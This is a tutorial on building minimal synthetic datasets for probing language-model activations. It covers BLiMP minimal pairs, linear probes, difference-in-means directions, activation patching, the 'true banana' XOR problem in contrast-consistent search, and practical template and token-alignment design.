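# Designing minimal synthetic datasets to test what language models represent internally

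## What a minimal dataset is and what it can show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Between input and output, it computes many intermediate vectors. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work inside, and they try to establish which properties of the text those vectors encode, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a statement is true. A common tool for this is a minimal dataset, a small set of artificial prompts, often built in pairs, that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. A consistent difference between the vectors must then come from that property or from something the designer failed to hold constant.

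### Minimal pairs, from phonology to BLiMP

The method is older than language models. In phonology, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "let" and "lit". Linguists of the mid-twentieth century used these pairs to work out the sound systems of undescribed languages. Syntacticians do the same with sentences. English speakers accept "The cats annoy Tim" as grammatical but reject "The cats annoys Tim". The sentences differ only in the form of the verb, so only subject-verb agreement can explain the difference in judgment.

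In 2016 Linzen and colleagues tested neural networks on sentence pairs they made by switching verbs in Wikipedia sentences between singular and plural. In 2018 Marvin and Linzen used generated pairs and covered more kinds of grammatical contrast. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), widened the coverage to 12 areas of English grammar, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. A script makes the pairs by filling templates (sentence frames with slots) from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. To check the labels, twenty people each judged five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of pairs, and individual judgements agreed 88.6% of the time. A model passes a pair if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, the best of the four models tested, passed 81.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for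 guessing.

That score depends on comparing the sentences within a pair. Outside a pair, probability is a poor guide to grammar, because length, rare words and odd meanings all lower it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that people are almost certainly more likely to produce a common error like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than a long, unusual sentence with perfect grammar. It is therefore hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it separates "ungrammatical" from "unlikely". The same pairs can also be used to take measurements inside the model.

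### From a prompt to activations

A model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of this running vector, called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token sentence gives 480 activations of 1,600 numbers each. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

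Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations over "The cats" are identical in the two sentences about Tim and first differ at "annoy" and "annoys". A researcher therefore has to choose a read-out position, the token whose activation goes into the analysis. Many choose the final punctuation mark, where the model has processed the whole sentence.

What would it mean to say that one of these vectors *represents* grammaticality? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria: the activations carry information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can also misrepresent the property. Philosophers dispute the details. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and objects to tying representation to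 a single task, since a real representation should help explain behaviour across many. Experimental papers are usually looser than either, and "the model represents X" can stand for any of three claims:

1. **X is decodable.** A simple classifier can recover X from the activations. The test is accuracy on prompts held out from fitting.
2. **The direction is specific to X.** The classifier follows X and not some other property that accompanies X in the data. The test is to vary the two independently.
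3. **The model uses X.** What the model does next depends on this information. The test is to change the activations and watch the output.

### Decodability: probes, difference in means and AUROC

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general recipe. Take a trained model, record its activation x for each prompt, and train a second, separate classifier to predict the label y from x. When the classifier is linear, people call it a linear probe. The usual version is logistic regression:

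p(y = 1 | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here w, the probe's direction, is a vector with as many entries as the activation x, w · x is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large w.

A cheaper method needs no training. Average the activations of each class and subtract:

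θ = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference in means. The score of a new activation x is θ · x. If the researcher first subtracts the overall mean from the activations, a positive score counts as class 1.

Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions, even in two dimensions. Suppose that truth shifts an activation by (1, 0), and that an unrelated property, say formality of wording, shifts it by −1, 0 or 1 times (1, 1). Three true statements, one at each level of formality, land at (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Three false ones land at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The class means are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activation. Unpenalised logistic regression instead gives a multiple of (1, −1), because formality cancels out along that direction, where every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores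 0. This classifies the six points better than the difference in means does, but it is not the direction in which the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) make this argument for the difference in means in *The Geometry of Truth*. When the test data resemble the training data, they recover the lost accuracy by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which corrects for the overlap between features.

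AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks two classes without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. In the toy data, the difference in means gives the true statements scores of 0, 1 and 2 and the false ones scores of −1, 0 and 1. Of the nine possible true-false pairs, the true statement scores higher in six, ties in two and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Logistic regression gets an AUROC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that ranks every negative example above every positive one gives 0.

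*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on each layer of GPT-2 XL to tell BLiMP's grammatical sentences from its ungrammatical ones. It ran the same test on GloVe, a table of fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of each sentence's words so that word order was lost. GloVe scored above 0.9 on 26 of the 67 sets on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. A high score from GPT-2 XL on those sets is weak evidence that it represents syntax, since the label can be predicted from the choice of words. The paper left those sets out of its further analysis.

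### Specificity: the property or its companion

A direction can have a perfect AUROC and still partly track something other than truth. In a modified version of the toy example, being true adds 1 to the first coordinate, being long adds 1 to the second, and three of four true statements are long but only one of four false ones is. The class means are (1, 0.75) and (0, 0.25), so the difference in means is (1, 0.5). Every true statement still scores at least 1 and every false one at most 0.5, so the AUROC is 1. But lengthening a statement without changing its truth moves its score half as much as changing its truth would. If length had been balanced across the two classes, the direction would have been (1, 0).

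Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a score of this form, the target property plus a fraction of a nuisance property, to argue that one cannot tell from a probe's accuracy what it measures. Klein also found the effect in real models, using probes trained on restaurant reviews in which praise for the service mostly came with praise for the food. The probes were then tested on reviews where only the opinion of the food had been rewritten. In Qwen2.5-7B, among probes statistically tied with the best in AUROC, that edit moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect, though some of it remained on the restaurant reviews.

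Correlations of this kind can be hard to see in advance. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, such as noun or verb, which may rely mainly on information about which word is present, since most words belong largely to one category. More data of the same kind will not reveal this. The researcher needs prompts in which the property varies independently of the feature it is correlated with, and being able to write such prompts at will is a major reason to use artificial data.

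### Use: activation patching

An accurate and specific probe may still detect information the model doesn't use. In the toy example, the later layers might depend only on the second coordinate, in which case the truth value encoded in the first would not affect the output. Belinkov attributes this problem to the two-step procedure, because the analysis no longer involves the model's own task once the activations have been saved.

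Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the model's output on a task. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt, replacing the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves towards what the first prompt would have produced, the saved activation contains something that affects the output. Marks and Tegmark, for example, had a model label statements TRUE or FALSE. They copied activations from a prompt ending with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada into one ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, one position and layer at a time, and recorded how the output shifted between the two answers. In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations that affected the answer included those at the end of the statement and at its full stop.

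Patching identifies where in a model the relevant information is. To test a direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved. On their scale, 0 is no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. They derived directions from statements about cities and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

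Probing and patching results can differ in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some late-layer activations that had no effect on the answer when patched. Patching some middle-layer activations changed the answer, even though probes found little information in them.

Evidence of use does not establish specificity either, so the three claims build on each other less than their numbering suggests. Marks and Tegmark also took a direction from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether its last token was likely. When added to false statements, this direction scored 0.70, close to the truth direction's score, but it classified truth worse than chance on some datasets. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, which may be why the model's answers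 changed. The intervention alone could not have distinguished truth from likelihood.

### A recent case: grammaticality in 25 models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested the simplest of these tools, a difference in means, on minimal pairs. They computed the direction from example sentences in the linguistics literature, using the last layer's activation at the closing punctuation mark, and tested it on all 67 BLiMP sets in 25 models of 14 million to 14 billion parameters. A set counted as a success if the direction beat directions fitted to shuffled labels, significantly and by at least five percentage points. The smallest model, Pythia-14m, succeeded on 13.4% of the sets, and Qwen3-14B succeeded on 94.0%. These successes show decodability on sentences from a different source than those used to compute the direction.

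Most of Li and Kim's work went into testing whether the direction was specific to grammaticality. If it tracked probability instead, it should fail when fitted to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. When they fitted it to such sentences, the largest drop in accuracy for any model was 3.19 points. Semantic plausibility had a slight effect, with accuracy falling by 1.06 points on average when the test sentences were nonsensical. They also computed directions for plausibility, factual truth and other things that make a sentence sound better or worse, and subtracted what these shared with the grammaticality direction. It still worked about as well. Subtracting directions taken from other grammar sets stopped it from working, as expected if they all represent grammaticality.

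This is good evidence that the direction is mostly about grammar, but the direction is a weak classifier. In the five models with the strongest signal, the successful directions averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%. They also did better on the kind of violation they came from than on others. This fits an earlier result in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared the activation differences of 150,000 minimal pairs in more than 100 models and found that these differences line up strongly with fine-grained grammatical categories and only weakly with broad ones.

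Li and Kim make no claim about use and leave causal links to future work. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, ran patching on minimal pairs generated with an extended version of the BLiMP scripts. One of their pairs contrasts "The man knows who the teacher liked", which can end there, with "The man knows that the teacher liked", which needs an object. Seven constructions of this type relied on the same few components in the middle layers of Pythia 1B. They found no shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which need a negation, a question or something similar before them. These results concern two particular dependencies, and it is still unknown whether any model uses a general grammaticality direction.

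### Why researchers build small artificial sets, and the price

Synthetic examples are easy to label. A template that generates "The cats annoys Tim" also marks it as ungrammatical, and people need to check only a sample to confirm that the labels are right. Real text contains few clean violations, so Warstadt and colleagues had to generate all of BLiMP to get enough of them under full control. Truth is harder to label than grammar, so Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, which also meant that a failed probe would not merely reflect a model's ignorance of the facts. Synthetic datasets take little work to produce and analyze, since a script can write a thousand pairs as easily as ten and a difference in means takes one pass of the model over each prompt.

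Controlling the dataset also removes distracting variation. The statements in Marks and Tegmark's templated datasets differ little except in whether they are true. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, true and false statements visibly separate when the activations are plotted along their two main axes of variation. In a dataset of mixed documents, variation in topic and style could easily hide this difference.

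Minimal datasets give up variety. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues concede that some sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That answers the objection when a test compares the two sentences' probabilities, but it does not show that a direction found in the model's activations on such sentences also appears when the model processes ordinary prose. Several such directions have failed on realistic text.

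A narrow dataset also does not settle which property a direction represents. Uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate cleanly, as do those of the form "x is smaller than y", but the direction from false to true in one set is opposite to that in the other. A researcher who had built only the first set would have had no reason to doubt that its direction represented truth.

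## Turning a claim into conditions: the "true banana" dataset

LLaMA-2-13B's truth direction may reverse between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements because the model represents whether the first number is larger rather than whether the statement is true. This hypothesis and the hypothesis that the model represents truth make the same predictions for "larger than" statements but opposite predictions for "smaller than" statements. A researcher who had written down both hypotheses in advance would have known to build datasets of both kinds of statement.

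To design a minimal dataset, a researcher first lists the hypotheses that could explain the expected result and the combinations of properties a prompt could have (the cells of the dataset), then works out what each hypothesis predicts in each cell. The cells worth building are those where the predictions differ. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind did this in an online discussion in 2023. They disagreed about what could explain a published experiment's result, and they reduced the disagreement to four two-word prompts.

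### Contrast-consistent search and the banana problem

The experiment concerned contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 for finding a truth direction without any labels. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair: a text x⁺ that ends with "Yes" and a text x⁻ that ends with "No". Exactly one of the two is correct, so a probe p that reads correctness should give them probabilities that sum to one. CCS trains a linear probe to minimise this loss, summed over all pairs:

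[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not sum to one, and the second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input. CCS classifies a question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

A probe could use whether the text ends with "Yes" as a shortcut. To prevent this, CCS normalises the activations before training. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, does the same for "No", and rescales both groups. Both groups then have a mean of zero.

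In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) tried CCS on film reviews, with contrast pairs that called the review "positive" or "negative". In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods classified the reviews well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. The simpler methods now sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the 50 CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting point. In a less contrived test, the prompt included a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers also proved that for any yes-or-no property of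 the questions, there is a probe with zero loss that classifies by that property, so a low loss does not show that a probe has found the intended one.

Marks did not see how a *linear* probe could have done it. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a banana detector gives them the same probability. Its loss would be 2 on every banana pair and 1 on every shed pair, whereas a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25.

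Shah replied that the probe had learned an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two properties holds. Here the properties were "ends with banana" and "has the negative label". On a banana pair, this probe gives 1 to the positive text and 0 to the negative one. On a shed pair, it gives 0 to the positive text and 1 to the negative one. The loss is zero in both cases, and the averaged answer is 1 for every banana pair and 0 for every shed pair.

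But a linear probe cannot normally read an XOR. If each property has its own axis, the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, and XOR groups the opposite corners, which no straight line can separate. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows this with two yes-or-no inputs mapped at random into 64 dimensions. A linear probe predicted whether the inputs matched with 50.1% accuracy, while a quadratic probe, which can also use products of the entries, reached 100%. For Shah's account to be correct, the model must compute the XOR and store it along a third direction.

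Shah thought that language models store a, b and their XOR along separate directions, at least in settings like this one. Later layers can then read any yes-or-no function of a and b linearly, which could be useful. CCS's normalisation removes the label direction but leaves the XOR direction in place. Stronger normalisation is not an obvious remedy, because CCS is meant to find an XOR too. Whether the text is correct depends on whether the label matches the review's sentiment.

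### Four prompts and what each hypothesis predicts

Marks found the general form of this claim hard to believe and proposed a test using prompts whose first word is "true" or "false" and whose second word is "banana" or "shed". The test is to train a probe to tell "true" from "false" on the banana prompts only, then try it on the shed prompts.

Let a be the property "the first word is *true*" and b the property "the second word is *banana*". Suppose the model encodes a, b and a XOR b along three perpendicular directions with strengths s_a, s_b and s_x, adding the strength when the property holds and subtracting it when it does not. The four activations are then:

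| Prompt | a | b | a XOR b | Activation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true banana | yes | yes | no | (s_a, s_b, −s_x) | training |
| false banana | no | yes | yes | (−s_a, s_b, s_x) | training |
| true shed | yes | no | yes | (s_a, −s_b, s_x) | test |
| false shed | no | no | no | (−s_a, −s_b, −s_x) | test |

In the banana prompts, a XOR b is always the opposite of a. In the shed prompts, it always equals a. The training data therefore cannot tell a probe which of the two to use, and a probe fitted by difference in means uses both in proportion to their strengths:

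θ = (2s_a, 0, −2s_x)

The middle entry is zero because b never varies in training. Taking the product of θ with each activation gives "true banana" a score of 2(s_a² + s_x²) and "true shed" a score of 2(s_a² − s_x²). The two "false" prompts get the same scores with a minus sign. With the threshold at zero, the share of the training margin that is left on the new cell is

(s_a² − s_x²) / (s_a² + s_x²)

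If the XOR is half as strong as a, with strengths of 1 and 2, the share is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 60%. The probe still classifies every shed prompt correctly, only less confidently. The rival hypotheses come out as follows, with scores scaled so that the training prompts get +1 and −1:

| What the activations encode | true banana | false banana | true shed | false shed | Accuracy on "shed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
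| a alone | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 100% |
| a at strength 2, XOR at strength 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 100% |
| a and XOR equally strongly | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| XOR alone, because normalisation removed a | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0% |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The training columns are identical in the first four rows, so training accuracy on "banana" cannot distinguish them. A score of 50% on "shed" could mean either "equally strongly" or "neither" unless the researcher also reports the result on new banana prompts.

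Marks derived the 50% row and used it to argue against Shah. If models stored XORs of everything at full strength, a probe should fail whenever any property changes between its training and test data, yet probes often transfer reasonably well. Shah expected *a* to be more prominent than the XOR, and so predicted that an ordinary probe would have high accuracy, which would drop to about 0% only after normalisation had removed *a*. Shah also thought that a training set of two prompts would be too noisy and suggested putting random sentences before the two words.

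For that normalisation, CCS averages over all the "true" prompts. Half of them contain "banana" and half contain "shed", so the XOR cancels out of the average and the normalisation removes only a. Averaging over the banana prompts alone would remove the XOR as well.

Real activations are noisy, so a smaller margin reduces accuracy. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1 and every direction has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. With enough training prompts to estimate θ precisely, the probe classifies about 99% of new banana prompts correctly but only 91% of shed prompts. The drop comes from the tilt in the probe's direction, but someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that shed prompts are harder.

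A researcher can measure the tilt without knowing the strengths. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a general version of the margin result, using shapes and colours. A probe for shape trained on red objects transfers to blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for the two colours align. The cosine between the directions measures this alignment. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In the banana dataset, the cosine between the true-minus-false directions for "banana" and "shed" equals the ratio above. Half the sum of the two directions gives the part due to a, and half their difference gives the part due to the XOR. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) makes the same split for truth and negation, writing each fact in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false).

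### What Marks found in LLaMA-2-13B

In January 2024 Marks published *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, which describes experiments that were meant to prove Shah wrong but supported him instead.

Marks used roughly 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and the negation of each. Half of the statements, along with their negations, got the prefix "Alice:" and the rest got "Bob:". The dataset therefore crossed three properties: whether the prefix was "Alice", whether the statement contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations at layer 14 on the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%.

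The critical target was "Alice" XOR "not", which is true when a statement either comes from Alice or contains "not", but not both. It would be natural for a model to compute "not" XOR "true", because that tells it whether the city is in the named country, but it is hard to think of a use for "Alice" XOR "not". The probe for it was nonetheless near-perfect, like the other XOR probes. Marks then centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, as CCS does with its two endings. After this, a linear probe could no longer detect "not" itself, but probes could still detect its XORs with "Alice" and with truth. Moving the names to the end of the statements did not change the outcome, and neither did switching to prompts made of random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

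The baseline for these accuracies is 75%, unlike in most probing results. A linear probe that has access only to a and b can get 75% on their XOR by computing "a or b", which is correct in three of the four cells.

The transfer results matched Shah's prediction for ordinary probes. A truth probe trained on statements with "Alice:" worked well on statements with "Bob:", so the equal-strength hypothesis is wrong for that pair of properties. Transfer from unnegated to negated statements was worse. That fits the margin formula if the XOR of truth and "not" is strong, as one would expect, since this XOR is a natural property: whether the city is in the country. Marks also looked at the activations' principal components, which are directions ordered from most to least variation. "Not" appeared along the first component and "Alice" along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the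 sixth.

An XOR can therefore be almost perfectly decodable and still do little harm to transfer, because decoding depends on the XOR's strength relative to the noise, while transfer depends on its strength relative to a. The fact that a probe can decode an XOR is weak evidence of how much that XOR will distort other probes.

### Why would a model encode a useless XOR?

The discussion produced several explanations, and later papers bear on some of them.

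Marks tested whether XORs arise by chance. They might, because a network passes its inputs through many layers of nonlinear functions, and something in the result is bound to correlate with any given XOR. Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter of LLaMA-2-13B, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but they did not beat 75% on the XOR. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) did prove, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, that a wide enough one-layer network with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, provided that few inputs are active at once. The XOR is then readable too, since a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), and they suggest this might explain Marks's findings. But the theorem is about very wide networks, and the effect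 did not appear in Marks's direct test on the shuffled LLaMA.

The version Marks found most plausible relies on what the model has learned. A trained model computes many features that are useful for its task, and some will happen to correlate with nonlinear combinations of a and b. If a is "first name Michael" and b is "last name Jordan", it is useful for the model to represent "is Michael Jordan", which is a AND b. For arbitrary properties like "Alice" and "not", no single feature is enough, but a probe could add up weak signals from many. Marks was not fully satisfied with this, because near-perfect accuracy would require either many such features or very clean ones. In a related simulation, another participant sent random inputs through ten untrained layers, and the XOR of two inputs became readable only when the input vector contained many copies of each.

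Another participant suggested that a and b interfere with each other. If the same attention heads (the components that move information between positions) help to compute both, the two computations compete for capacity, so the model represents a slightly differently when b is present. A linear probe could detect any systematic difference of this kind. Small models should then show the effect too, with small margins. A check on Pythia-70m gave this only weak support, since probes beat 75% accuracy only at the last layer, at one point in training.

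Shah suggested that models might represent XORs because they are useful. The effect of "not" on a statement's truth is an XOR, so a model might learn to combine "not" with whatever else is in the sentence, and "Alice" XOR "not" would be a by-product. Marks thought this explanation was sensible for "not" but saw no comparable one for "true" XOR "banana".

Marks also worried about the number of features. If models store the XOR of any two features, they should also store XORs of XORs, so N features would become about 2^N. Shah answered that basic features are more salient than derived ones whether XORs are accidental or useful. Accidental XORs should get weaker as more features are combined. If XORs are useful, complicated ones will be less useful, and training will devote less of the model's capacity to them. Marks accepted that this would reduce the problem, but pointed out that a weaker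 XOR still changes the direction somewhat.

### Later tests

One participant in the discussion tried to replicate the finding on a different model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews prefixed with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes got over 90% on the name and on the review's sentiment, but at best 75% on their XOR, which is what a probe would score by computing "a or b" instead. The result is preliminary, but it is reason enough not to assume that every XOR is present in every model.

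The best support for Shah's reading of the banana experiment comes from an attempt to repair CCS. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) shows algebraically how an XOR direction lets an irrelevant word affect CCS even after normalisation. Its remedy is to average the two activations of each contrast pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and normalise within each cluster. In the banana dataset, this means normalising the banana pairs and the shed pairs separately, which removes the XOR of the word and the label. When random words were added to film reviews, the remedy raised the accuracy of CCS in Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, and that of a simpler method based on the first principal component from 0.51 to 0.81. A probe trained with labels got 0.94. The XOR account predicts such a gain, though clustering may also remove other differences between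 the two groups of texts.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The networks learned a circuit in which every neuron contributes to every output. A linear read-out from this circuit can recover any function of two inputs, including XOR. Reading out an XOR takes larger weights than reading out one of the inputs, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will favour the input. This gives a concrete mechanism for Shah's claim about salience, although only in a toy model.

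The most recent evidence comes from linguistics and supports something like interference. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) split the representation of a word in context into a part due to the word, a part due to its class (such as noun or verb), and an interaction, which is whatever the sum of the first two leaves out. In a dataset of two crossed yes-or-no properties, the interaction is the XOR component. All six language models tested had this interaction, and part of speech could be recovered from it with up to 0.94 accuracy. A model trained on an artificial language also had one even when the language was purely additive, so at least some of this structure comes from the architecture rather than from anything useful in the data.

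In those models the interaction also overlapped with the other two parts, whereas the derivation above assumed that all three directions are perpendicular. If the XOR direction overlaps with the direction for b, the probe picks up some of b even though b never varied in training, and switching from "banana" to "shed" moves all the test scores up or down together. Accuracy at the old threshold can then drop sharply even though the probe still ranks "true" above "false". Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, so it is worth reporting both AUROC and accuracy.

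### Properties that never vary

A property held constant in training can still tilt the direction found. Every banana prompt contains "banana", so the word has no correlation with the label, but the direction is still tilted if the model encodes the XOR. Researchers usually look for confounds by checking whether anything else in the prompts varies with the label, which would not reveal this problem. Controlling a dataset tightly also means holding many properties constant.

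A crossed design fixes this by including all four cells in the training data in equal numbers. The XOR is then as common among the "true" prompts as among the "false" ones, and the difference in means becomes (2s_a, 0, 0). If the model encodes only the XOR, the difference in means is zero and the probe fails in training, where the researcher will notice it. Crossing "larger than" with "smaller than" statements would have exposed the number hypothesis in the same way.

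Marks drew a stronger conclusion, that finding a good direction requires training data that varies in every feature the model represents linearly. Nobody can build such a dataset, since crossing just ten yes-or-no properties already takes 1,024 cells. Shah's point about salience suggests that it is also unnecessary, because most XORs are probably too weak to matter much. Priority should go to properties that are likely to differ between the dataset and the text on which the probe will later run. For example, if every training prompt for a "being tested" probe is a multiple-choice question, question format should be among the first properties crossed.

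Results for crossed properties should be reported separately for each cell. A probe trained on "banana" and tested on an even mix of both words would score 75% if a and the XOR were equally strong, because it would classify all the banana prompts correctly and perform at chance on the rest. A probe that is 75% accurate on each word would have the same overall score.

Crossing also matters for datasets in which the label depends on two words. For example, "The sentiment of this review is positive" tends to be correct when a film review contains a word like "great", and "the sentiment of this review is negative" tends to be correct when it does not. If a model stores the XOR of "contains *great*" and "ends with *positive*", a linear probe can use it to guess well whether the text is correct, even if the model does not represent correctness itself. Marks suspected that CCS had worked this way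 on film reviews in fairly small models. The hypothesis table for such a dataset needs a row for that XOR, and the dataset needs reviews for which the XOR gives the wrong answer, such as a negative review that contains "great".

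## Writing the pairs: templates, tokens and positions

Marks's banana test has four cells with one prompt in each, so anything peculiar to those four prompts could explain its result. A claim about a property needs many prompts per cell that express the same values in different words and sentence frames. It helps to settle the wording before recording any activations, because some prompts will have to be dropped for how they tokenize or how the model behaves on them.

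### The contrast and its wordings

The designer first states the contrast as a property rather than as a pair of words. In the running example, the label can be whether a prompt contains a word meaning "true" or one meaning "false", and the distractor can be whether the prompt names a fruit or a building. A direction for this label would show that the model groups "true" with "correct", but not that the model represents whether statements are true.

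The next step is to list what must stay fixed within a pair. Here the two prompts need the same frame, punctuation, distractor word and number of tokens. Writing the list tends to reveal small problems. For instance, a frame with an article before the slot would change in two places if one prompt used "a shed" and the other "an apple".

Each value then gets several wordings. For their pairs about words like "who", Kumon and Yanaka used several such words and varied the next word that the model had to predict, so that they wouldn't mistake a mechanism that handles only "who" for a syntactic one.

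For the running example, six word sets might look like this:

| Set | "True" word | "False" word | Fruit | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | banana | shed |
| 2 | correct | incorrect | apple | garage |
| 3 | accurate | inaccurate | lemon | barn |
| 4 | valid | invalid | cherry | cabin |
| 5 | right | wrong | mango | hotel |
| 6 | real | fake | peach | castle |

They fill four templates:

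1. The card says {label} and the sign says {distractor}.
2. Ana wrote {label} before {distractor}.
3. Under {distractor} someone typed {label}.
4. The list starts with {distractor} and ends with {label}.

Three of the "false" words are the "true" word with the prefix "in-", so a probe could learn the prefix instead of the meaning. Sets 5 and 6 have no such prefix, which makes them good candidates for the test data.

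### Token counts and alignment

Tokenizers often have different tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it, as in the vocabulary analysed in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), and they split rarer words into several tokens. The designer should therefore count tokens in the finished prompt rather than in the word list.

Two prompts with the same number of tokens can still have corresponding parts at different positions. Suppose a tokenizer splits "inaccurate" and "banana" in two but keeps "accurate" and "shed" whole. "Inaccurate, shed" and "accurate, banana" then both have four tokens, but the comma is third in one and second in the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule than equal length in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They altered activations to see whether a model would switch between "is" and "are"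 after five-word openings such as "The key near the cabinets". They required the two openings in a pair to have word boundaries at the same token positions and identical tokens after the subject. Each answer also had to be a single token, and adding it could not change the tokens before it.

Activation patching depends on this alignment because it copies vectors position by position. A probe trained only on the last token is less affected by misalignment, but it may classify sentences by length if those in one class are longer.

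The simplest remedy for a misaligned pair is to drop it. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies whether models guess a drug's properties from parts of its name, compared each real name with three partly or wholly invented versions. It kept a set only if the four names had the same number of tokens and the four full prompts did too. After a further check on the model's answers, 168 sets remained. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) kept prompts of unequal length. It matched the section headings that the prompts shared and interpolated the positions between them, so positions within a section match only approximately. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) inserted pad tokens until each segment had the same length. Padding can change the model's answer, so it discarded the prompts with a large shift. If enough pairs remain, dropping the misaligned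 ones is better because it leaves the other prompts unchanged.

Comparing the two prompts in a pair won't reveal an error they share. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, describes one that is easy to make with chat models. The chat template inserts the token that marks the start of a text, and the tokenizer then inserts it again. With the doubled token, Yen's probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct was at chance (AUROC 0.534). Removing the duplicate changed both the AUROC and the layer that Yen's procedure selected. Printing the tokens of one finished prompt is enough to reveal the duplicate.

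### The read-out position

The read-out token should be the same in every prompt and come after both slots. All four templates end in a full stop, so any difference between the activations there must come from the earlier text. Reading the last word instead would be a mistake, because in templates 3 and 4 that word is the label itself and a probe could succeed by recognising the token.

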